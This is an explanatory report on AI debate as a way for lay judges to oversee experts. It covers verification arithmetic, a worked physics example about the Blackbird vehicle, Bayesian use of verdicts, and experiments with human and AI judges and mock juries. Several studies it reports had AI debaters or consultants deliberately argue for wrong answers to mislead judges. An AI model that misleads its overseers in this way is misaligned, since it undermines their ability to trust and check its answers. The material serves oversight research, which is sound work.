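For example, suppose a false claim would fail at least half of the possible checks. The verifier picks checks at random and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, which requires a score of 20. The score starts at 1 and doubles with each pass, so it is 16 after four passes and 32 after five. If the verifier carries out one check in ten incorrectly, the limit $q$ rises to 0.55. Five passes then give a score of 19.9, so the verifier needs a sixth.

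More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. If one check in ten gives the wrong result, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) of surviving all six checks. If one in a hundred does, five checks are enough, and a true claim survives them at least 95% of the time. A judge should therefore prefer a few easy checks to many difficult ones.

The main example is an AI model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. An organiser checks it by drawing requirements at random and comparing the times. This works badly if there is only one clash among 100 requirements, since each random check misses it 99% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to the 5% target would take 299 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements. In a debate, an opponent who had found the clash would point out that Lee is speaking from 10:00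 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15. The judge then needs only one check. But if the schedule passes that check, the judge learns only that this opponent found nothing worse.

Most engineering disputes have no complete list of requirements to draw from, so a council usually can't calculate $q$. It can still give credit only for passed checks. The procedure has not been tested with people. In simulations with AI models on both sides, the answers that passed without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

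### Checks that need no training

A judge without technical training can do several kinds of check:

- Compare the units. Stress is force divided by area, so a formula that multiplies them can't give a stress.
- Try an extreme case. If a formula for how far traffic bends a girder gives a positive answer for an empty road, something is wrong with it.
- Ask where a conserved quantity goes. The momentum argument against the EmDrive works this way.
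- Redo the arithmetic, including any conversion from one unit to another.
- Open the source that a debater quotes and see whether it is about the same thing. A strength limit for new steel may not apply to a girder from 1930.
- Do a small experiment, like Blinder's with an ice cube in a beaker.

Failing a check can be enough to reject a claim, provided the judge has done the check properly, but passing rules out only the kind of mistake the check can detect. For example, comparing units will reveal that someone forgot to divide by an area, but not that they forgot to divide by two. Conservation laws are powerful but easy to misuse, because the judge has to account for everything that carries energy or momentum into or out of the system.

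### A vehicle that outruns the wind

Blackbird is a wheeled vehicle with a large propeller and no motor. Rick Cavallaro and John Borton designed and built it to travel directly downwind faster than the wind. Sailing boats can get downwind faster than the wind by zigzagging, but doing it in a straight line sounds impossible, because once the vehicle matches the wind's speed, the air is still relative to it. If it goes any faster, it meets a headwind.

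Blackbird's propeller is turned by its rolling wheels, through a chain, and not by the wind. The propeller then pushes air backwards. In a debate, the opponent could argue that this is perpetual motion, because driving the propeller makes the wheels drag and the propeller can at best make up for that drag. The supporter would object that the propeller needs less power than the wheels supply, because the air is moving in the same direction as the vehicle.

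If the opponent disputes this, it becomes the decisive claim, and the judge can settle it with one rule: power is force multiplied by speed. Suppose Blackbird is travelling at 15 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second. The ground passes under the wheels at 15 metres per second, so a drag of 100 newtons at the wheels yields

$$100 \times 15 = 1{,}500 \text{ watts}$$

The air meets the propeller at only 5 metres per second. Ideally, pushing with 100 newtons therefore needs

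$$100 \times 5 = 500 \text{ watts}$$

The thrust cancels the drag and leaves 1,000 watts to cover losses or push harder. Drela (2009), in *Dead-Downwind Faster Than The Wind (DDWFTTW) Analysis*, gave the general condition. If $V$ is the vehicle's speed, $W$ the wind's speed and $\eta$ the combined efficiency of the wheels, gears and propeller, the propeller's thrust exceeds the wheels' drag when

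$$\frac{V}{V-W}\,\eta > 1$$

Here the fraction equals 3, so the efficiency only has to exceed one third. At 60% efficiency, the propeller would push with 180 newtons against 100 newtons of drag at the wheels, leaving 80 newtons to overcome rolling resistance and air drag.

The judge can test this argument without knowing any aerodynamics. The units are right, because a newton times a metre per second is a watt. The judge can answer the charge of perpetual motion by considering the case with no wind. $W$ is then zero and the fraction equals 1, so the vehicle would need an efficiency above 100%. According to the formula, therefore, Blackbird can't keep going in still air.

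Conservation of energy requires a source for the extra 1,000 watts. Seen from the ground, the air moves forward at 10 metres per second and the propeller pushes it back with 100 newtons. That slows the air and takes $100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ watts from it, which equals the surplus. The opponent had left the wind's energy out of the calculation.

At exactly the wind's speed, the denominator $V - W$ is zero, which seems to allow an infinite force. Alexander Kusenko, a physics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised this objection in 2021. In Vice's *Science YouTuber Wins $10,000 Bet With Physicist*, Derek Muller, who makes the YouTube channel Veritasium, replied by comparing the propeller to a lever, which in theory can also lift an infinite weight when one arm has zero length. Drela explained more fully that a real propeller's efficiency also falls towards zero at that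 point, so the force stays finite.

These calculations show that such a vehicle is possible, but not that anyone has built one. The judge can check whether someone has in the records of the North American Land Sailing Association. According to its page *Direct Upwind and Downwind Record Attempts*, Cavallaro drove Blackbird directly downwind at 27.7 miles per hour on 2 July 2010, in a sustained wind of 10 miles per hour. The association published its observers' reports and says the vehicle had no motor, battery or flywheel to store energy.

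The judge can also check whether the record fits the theory. For 27.7 miles per hour in a 10-mile-per-hour wind, the fraction is 27.7 divided by 17.7, or about 1.56, so the efficiency must have been above 64%. Drela cautiously estimated 90% for the gears and 90% for friction on the propeller blades. If the wheels don't slip, the combined efficiency is 81%, which leaves some room for the energy the propeller wastes stirring up the air.

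Kusenko remained unconvinced after Muller drove Blackbird in a May 2021 video. He thought that gusts had sped the vehicle up and then died down, so it only seemed to outrun the wind. The two men bet $10,000 on whether it really could. Veritasium's *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong* names Bill Nye, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Sean Carroll as witnesses to the signing of the bet. Muller sent Kusenko data showing that Blackbird had accelerated over two minutes, which a passing gust would not easily explain.

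A treadmill gives a better test of the gust theory. If the belt runs backwards at 10 kilometres per hour in a still room, the air moves forwards at 10 kilometres per hour relative to the belt. A cart that stays in one place is moving at wind speed, and a cart that creeps forward is moving faster than the wind without help from gusts. The engineer and YouTuber Xyla Foxlin built a model that did this after some design changes. The educational website Science Buddies offers a project based on Foxlin's model that takes two to five days, costs $100 to $150 and requires a 3D printer. It recommends a guard around the propeller because the blades can injure people.

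Kusenko paid the $10,000. Muller said Kusenko had conceded, but ScienceAlert reported that Kusenko accepted only that Blackbird could go slightly faster than the wind for short periods. The payment therefore settled the bet, but not whether the vehicle can stay ahead of a steady wind. The 2010 record and the treadmill tests are much better evidence on that question.

The coverage also shows why a judge should open the original source. ScienceAlert reports that Muller himself drove at 27.7 miles per hour in a 10-mile-per-hour wind. The sailing association gives the same figures for Cavallaro's 2010 run, so ScienceAlert probably confused the two.

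A judge who relied on testimony would probably have believed the physics professor over the YouTuber. Kusenko was not the only expert to be wrong about this. Blue Planet Times' *Downwind Noir* quotes a leading figure who dismissed the project as "utterly impossible" and later took it back.

### From a verdict to a probability

Often the judge can check only part of the argument, or the council has to rely on a judge's verdict without repeating the checks. It then needs to know how far the verdict should change its mind. Let $p$ be the probability that the council gave the claim beforehand, and let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same for true and false claims. If the judge accepts the claim, Bayes' rule gives the new probability $p'$:

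$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose the council thought a claim had a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. If a judge that accurate finds the claim true, the odds are multiplied by $0.576/0.424$, or 1.36, and the probability rises only to 13%. Khan and colleagues found that people were right about 88% of the time when they judged debates about stories they hadn't read. The same verdict from a judge that accurate multiplies the odds by 7.3 and raises the probability to 45%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

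This calculation assumes the judge didn't already consider how unlikely the claim was. If the judge also started at 10% and accepted the claim only because the debate overcame those doubts, the council would count the same doubts twice. The judge should therefore try to report what the debate showed and leave the starting probability to the council.

Equal accuracy on true and false claims is often a poor assumption too. The multiplier is really the chance that the judge accepts a true claim divided by the chance that the judge accepts a false one. Consider two judges who are both right 88% of the time when half the claims are true:

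| | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | A 10% claim rises to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting judge | 98% | 22% | 33% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 2% | 81% |

The strict judge's approval is much stronger evidence because it is rarely mistaken. This is another reason to value critics who mainly stop judges from approving wrong answers. A strict judge's rejection is weaker evidence, however, because the rejected claim is often true.

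### Adding more judges

A council could ask three people to judge the same debate. If each is right with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3a^2 - 2a^3$$

If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right 61.3% of the time. If each is right 88% of the time, the majority is right 96.0% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes, extends this to larger groups. If independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, adding more of them brings the majority's chance of being right closer to 100%. If they are more often wrong, the majority is right less often than a single voter. Before the debates, people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments* were right only 41.3% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would be right 37% of the time.

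The council should ask how the judges voted, because a unanimous verdict means much more than a split one. When two judges accept a claim and one rejects it, one acceptance cancels out the rejection, and the result is worth exactly as much as one judge's verdict. For a claim that started at 10%, the probabilities are:

| Verdict | Each judge right 57.6% of the time | Each judge right 88% of the time |
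| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge accepts | 13% | 45% |
| Two accept, one rejects | 13% | 45% |
| All three accept | 22% | 98% |

The 98% figure depends heavily on the judges being independent. Suppose that in half of all cases they all vote the same way because they share the same strengths and blind spots, and in the other half they judge independently. Each judge is still right 88% of the time, but all three are now wrong together in about 6.1% of cases, up from 0.2%. A unanimous verdict for the claim then raises its probability from 10% to only 59%.

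Shared errors seem to be common among AI judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best individual model did better than the panel.

The evidence on human panels is less clear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* reports that voting groups were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Both figures are much higher than the groups' accuracy before the debate, but a plain vote added only about one point to the 61.3% accuracy of the pooled individual verdicts.

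Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. When people talked in small groups after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In panels of identical AI models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, although panels of different models did the opposite. Requiring the identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. It seems safest for a council to collect written verdicts before the judges talk.

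### When to withhold a verdict

The judge doesn't have to pick a winner. How sure a council needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If accepting a false claim costs $C_F$ and rejecting a true one costs $C_T$, the council should accept the claim only if its probability exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_T}$$

Suppose the claim is that the girder is safe, and trusting an unsafe girder would be twenty times as bad as closing a safe bridge. The threshold is then $20/21$, or about 95%. If the claim started at 50%, approval from one judge with 88% accuracy raises it only to 88%, so the bridge should stay closed for now. Approval from a second, independent judge would raise it to 98%.

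A judge's confidence can help decide whether a verdict is good enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. However, a judge may feel sure because of a rhetorical trick that went unnoticed. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, such tricks shifted verdicts, and most participants couldn't say afterwards which side had used one.

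A better test is whether the judge can name the check that decided the verdict and say what result would have reversed it. In the Blackbird debate, for example, the supporter would have lost if the propeller had needed 2,000 watts instead of 500. A judge who can say only that one engineer seemed to know more is relying on testimony, and should either ask the debaters for a claim that can be checked or tell the council that the debate hasn't settled the question.

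Some checks also need a measurement that nobody has taken. The judge can then say which measurement is missing and which result would support each side. Meanwhile, the council has to decide whether traffic may cross the bridge. It can follow the interactive-proof procedure's rule for when time runs out, and treat the claim that the girder is safe as rejected until someone takes the measurement.

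## How often non-experts judge correctly

A council can turn a judge's verdict into a probability only if it knows how often such judges are right. In experiments since 2022, people who judged debates chose the correct one of two answers between 58% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The highest figures come from debates about short stories and the lowest from debates about science and technology. All of the debates were ordinary exchanges of arguments, without recursion or cross-examination. A judge with a single decisive claim to check might therefore do better, but these experiments didn't test that.

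### Stories the judge has not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions are fairly easy for someone who has read the story but hard for someone who has skimmed it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. Then 194 workers on Mechanical Turk had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They could always open the story, and sometimes they also saw the extracts, either alone or with the arguments. The extracts made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't, and they did best with the extracts alone.

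Neither writer had replied to the other, so this was barely a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They picked the better half of a group of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement, and let them decline to answer. With only the story and the extracts, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments still made no difference when the researchers changed the scoring so that declining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. The researchers thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

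In both experiments, reading the arguments took time away from reading the evidence. Michael and colleagues instead kept the judge from reading the story and let the two sides answer each other over several rounds. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them students on New York University's debate team. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have matched the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were flawed. The judges came fairly close to that rate after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

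Many of the judges' mistakes were avoidable. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. A council could prevent this by requiring one more round. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence.

The advantage of debate disappeared when the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also a poor liar, and consultancy is only a hard test for a judge if the consultant can lie well. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right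 only 60% of the time.

Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those confident verdicts were right.

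Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Those 21 then spent five weeks on practice batches before the test began. A juror or councillor seeing a debate for the first time would probably do worse.

### Why a passage is easier to share than an understanding

A quotation from a story needs little explanation, but an engineer who wants to show a councillor why the stress at a weld is twice what the other side says may first have to explain how bending affects a girder. The opponent can attack that explanation too, and the councillor may wrongly think they understand it.

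Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They suggested using experimental data instead in debates about physics, and simulators in debates about mathematics. They also noted that stronger AI models may know things that no tool can easily verify. Much of what an engineer has learned from experience is also hard to verify with a tool.

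*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested AI judges on three sets of questions about an article they couldn't see. Most judges did better after a debate than without help, but every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate on these questions came from learning what the article said. A council that lacks a document should therefore ask for it. A debate is more useful when the councillors have read everything and still can't decide.

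In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained why researchers still rely so much on reading comprehension. Ideally they would use "sandwiching", which means giving non-experts an AI system and a procedure such as debate, then seeing whether they can perform as well as experts. Tasks that allow repeated tests are hard to find, because the experts have to know the answers, the non-experts must not, and a judge who learns some physics from earlier debates is less of a layperson in later ones. With reading comprehension, researchers can give the judge a new story each time.

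### AI judges that see the whole question

Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges on six sets of questions with no hidden text, each with 128 questions. These covered arithmetic, coding, logic, popular misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science, and one set included images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this comparison matters less to a council than whether its judge would have done just as well alone. On the five text-only sets, the answer depended on the judge:

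| AI judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no expertise gap. Only the two judges of intermediate strength resembled a layperson listening to experts, and debate helped them little or not at all. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no difference.

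These results don't transfer easily to people. The researchers pointed out that developers train AI models mostly to answer questions, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to the models, whereas people have listened to arguments all their lives. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Still, the study raised the possibility, obscured in the story experiments, that two opposing experts confuse a judge who already has all the information as often as they help.

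### People who can't program, judging code

A New York University group, including several people who had worked on the two story experiments that found a benefit, set out to test human judges with a real expertise gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot studies in which people with no programming experience saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. AI models argued for the answers, and the judges could search the web. Each pilot had five judges, who each judged two debates and two consultancies.

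| | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pilot: easier programs, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot: harder programs, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across both pilots, the judges were right 16 out of 20 times after debates and 19 out of 20 times after consultancies. With so few judgments, this is only weak evidence that debate works less well. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

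The write-up gives a better reason to disregard the result, which is that judges did too well under consultancy. If non-programmers depended on the experts, consultants defending wrong answers should often have fooled them, but in the first pilot none did. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" and a space, and the input was "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. The consultant had to defend 1, and could offer only an "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of the code. The judge kept asking for a concrete reason, got none, and chose 0. In the second pilot, a consultant stated that 14 is less than 5, which a non-programmer could see was false.

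The researchers could not get the models to lie competently. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. Harder questions reduced this problem, but then the honest debaters made mistakes too. Some of the easy questions also required no expertise, such as finding a number in a sequence where each term is the sum of the three before it (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24).

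The judges seldom searched the web, and when they did, they sometimes looked up the name of a variable, which has no meaning outside the program. This worried the researchers because a skilled liar could invent a consistent set of rules for the programming language, and a judge could discover the lie only by consulting an outside source. The researchers dropped the project in that form but said they did not regard the outcome as a negative result for debate.

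The pilots show that laypeople can catch experts who contradict themselves or dodge questions. But an engineer with years of practice defending designs would do either less often than these models did.

### Claims about COVID-19

The judges of the stories and programs had no reason to favour either answer in advance, but councillors often do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which most people had opinions. They screened 650 people on the recruitment service Prolific and selected 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted those views. The participants judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers.

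Each participant answered a question, then judged either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. The models had sources to cite, and the participant could question them over three rounds. Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultancy average combines two very different situations. In the detailed results, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who defended the right answer, and about 37% of the time after hearing one who defended a wrong answer. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up in half of the cases. Debate therefore offers some protection to a client who can't tell whether a single engineer is honest.

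Sceptical and mainstream judges gained about equally from debate, 7.0 and 6.9 points. With consultancy, sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, a smaller gain than from debate, though the difference could be chance. Mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to about 56%. Most of the evidence that adding an opponent helps therefore comes from mainstream judges, whose general views were already right.

Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of their own reliability than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so after consultancies they did worse than that. Even after debates they were overconfident, especially when they claimed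 to be more than 80% sure.

This study is closer to a public dispute than the earlier ones are, because the judges already had opinions, the claims were scientific, and the answer was not hidden in a document. But the subject was unusually familiar, since after a pandemic people know far more about masks than about, say, metal fatigue. Each judge also took part in several sessions and judged nearly nine debates on average, so the 448 debates provide less evidence than they would if each had a different judge.

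### Ten technologies most people know little about

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about them, with one true statement in each pair. The statements in one pair were that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and that it had failed to generate any plasma. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

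The study involved 507 people across five conditions. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them, who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

People who know nothing about a question should be right half the time, so 41.3% is a strange place to start. It reflects the design of the study. Before anything else, participants said which of two general statements they believed, such as whether anyone had ever achieved controlled fusion. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and they wrote the false statements to fit the wrong beliefs. Many participants were therefore misinformed and not just ignorant:

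| General belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Those who started with a wrong general belief gained the most, but their final accuracy was still below chance (50%). The group as a whole gained 16.3 points, more than half of which only brought it up to 50%. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the group's final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment shows that debate improved these judges but not that it made them better than chance.

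The comparison with consultancy has a similar weakness. The final accuracies differ by nine points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time in groups of this size. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, partly because fewer of its members had wrong general beliefs. But accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy both among people with correct general beliefs (70.2% compared with 58.3%) and among those with wrong ones (44.4% compared with 34.4%).

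The changes of mind give a clearer picture. They follow nearly the same pattern as those of the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study:

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Ten technologies, debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Ten technologies, consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

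Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but in debate, the opponent stopped people from being talked out of answers that were already right. The single consultant moved people toward right and wrong answers almost equally, and raised their average confidence by 16 points, compared with about 10 for debate.

High confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct verdict here than in the story debates. Carro and colleagues combined several groups of people who had read debates and found that 74% of the verdicts held with at least 75% confidence were right. The practised judges of the stories were right 94% of the time at the same threshold. A council shouldn't assume that all judges who say they are 75% sure are equally likely to be right.

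The group votes were right 62.5% of the time, but the groups never met. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and counted their individual verdicts as votes. Groups in which most members had a correct general belief were right 83.3% of the time, and the other groups 41.7%. If most of a council shares a misconception about old steel, voting won't do much to correct it.

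Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. This suggests that some readers learned about the subject rather than just remembering who seemed to have won, but the result is also consistent with guessing.

AI judges did not show the same improvement. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several others barely changed. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debates added little. This makes them poor stand-ins for laypeople on questions of this kind.

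The questions differ from most engineering disputes. Two fusion engineers would not disagree about whether the Joint European Torus ever produced plasma, and anyone outside the experiment could look it up. Participants were told not to consult other sources, and they couldn't test the claim by arithmetic or reasoning, so they had to decide which debater to believe. No specialist had checked the statements. One general statement counted as true was that 3D printing had "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which may or may not be right depending on what "organ" means.

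### The figure a council should use

The difference between 88% and 57.6% can't be attributed to subject matter alone, because the judges also worked under different conditions. The judges of the stories had weeks of practice, no prior opinions and quotations they could trust. The people who judged the ten technologies saw one debate each, often believed something false at the start, and had only the debaters' word for the facts. The COVID-19 judges were in between on most of these points and in accuracy. Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so the studies can't show which matters most. Verified evidence is a good candidate for the most important condition, and it is the easiest for a council to provide.

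It is more reasonable to assume that an untrained judge who hears an ordinary debate about an engineering question will be right 60% to 70% of the time than 88%. If the council thought there was a 50% chance that the girder was safe, a verdict of "safe" from a judge who is right 65% of the time would raise that probability only to 65%, far below the 95% needed to reopen the bridge.

The table lists the studies roughly from least to most similar to that situation. A dash means the study didn't include that comparison.

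| Study | Judges | Task | Right without help or beforehand | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 online workers | Stories, 90 seconds to look | Highest with extracts alone | – | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected judges | Stories, 5 minutes to look | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
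| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, who also debated | Hidden stories | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 practised judges | Hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Four AI models | Mathematics, code, logic, science | Mixed: better than debate for two judges | Lower than debate | Better than no help for one judge |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 5 non-programmers per pilot | Output of short programs | – | 10 of 10, then 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 in both |
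| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (consultancy) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people (debate), 80 (consultancy) | Ten technologies | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (consultancy) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

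## What courts and public inquiries show

Experiments on AI debate are recent, and most of their judges lost nothing by being wrong. Courts have asked laypeople to choose between experts for much longer. Jurors do the job that the judge does in an AI debate. Psychologists have tested how well jurors do it by staging mock trials in which the researchers know whose science is sound.

### Doubting both experts

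Much of this research responds to a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The court told trial judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. If some got through, the justices expected cross-examination and contrary evidence, such as an opposing expert, to limit the damage. The use of debate rests on a similar hope that non-experts will be less likely to accept unreliable claims if they hear an opponent challenge them.

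In 2008, the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested how an opposing expert affects mock jurors. The jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence, and the quality of that expert's methods varied between versions. Some jurors read no reply, while others read a prosecution expert who either gave ordinary opposing testimony or discussed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read an opposing expert returned more guilty verdicts whether the defence expert's work was good or bad, and whether or not the opponent discussed the methods. If opposition worked as the Supreme Court expected, it should have hurt the flawed testimony more than the sound testimony. Kovera explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that opposing testimony had made jurors doubt both experts.

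Making jurors doubt all experts equally doesn't help them find the right answer. Suppose that without an opponent, jurors believe 60% of experts with sound research and 60% of those with flawed research. If an opponent lowers both figures to 40%, the jurors are harder to convince, but an expert they believe is no more likely to be right than before. If the opponent lowers only the figure for flawed research, to 30%, jurors believe experts with sound research twice as often as those with flawed research. Psychologists call the first change scepticism and the second sensitivity.

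Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces the scepticism to two rules of thumb. Jurors think of paid experts as "hired guns", and they take a disagreement between experts as a sign that scientists haven't settled the question. Both rules have some merit, and Goldman also counted experts' interests as evidence. But both engineers in the girder dispute are paid, and they disagree with each other, so the council can't use these rules to decide which one to believe.

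Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three more studies, which included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial, and again found that a traditional opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. Research on eyewitnesses shows a similar pattern. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 studies from before 1995 in which an expert explained the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. Jurors became more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of them. Eight of the studies could also show whether jurors got better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak, and jurors improved in only two.

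More explanation doesn't necessarily help jurors judge evidence. New Jersey has a detailed jury instruction on eyewitness evidence, which takes about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, the longer version made mock jurors substantially less likely to convict, but no better at distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. The mock trial lasted only about 35 minutes, so the instruction may have had more influence than it would in a real trial.

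One change to the opposing expert's testimony did make jurors sensitive to the quality of the research. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in a study and show how each one undermined the conclusion. This gave jurors steps to follow instead of a second opinion to weigh against the first, which is also the purpose of narrowing a debate.

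In another mock trial, with 155 jurors, a defence expert explained why a hair comparison proved less than the prosecution's expert had said, and jurors returned more not-guilty verdicts. This does not establish that the defence expert helped jurors judge the evidence, because the hair testimony was invalid and jurors who had simply come to distrust all experts would also have acquitted more often.

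### Cross-examination in court

In cross-examination, one side in a court case questions the other side's witness, usually through a lawyer. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested it in 1999 with a case about a hostile workplace. They varied whether the expert's research measured what it was supposed to measure, and cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to the difference. A 2019 experiment with an unreliable psychological test had the same result. But in a 2015 experiment, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors see the flaw in a study that had no control group (a comparison group that goes without the treatment).

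Whether jurors recognise a flaw in a study probably depends on the kind of flaw. Anyone can understand the question "Compared with what?" once a lawyer asks it, but deciding whether a questionnaire measures hostility takes some knowledge of the field. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) fits this explanation. In the experiment, 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child abuse case in which the defence expert described a study of witness memory. In different versions, the study was sound, lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or could have been influenced by the experimenter's expectations. Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two.

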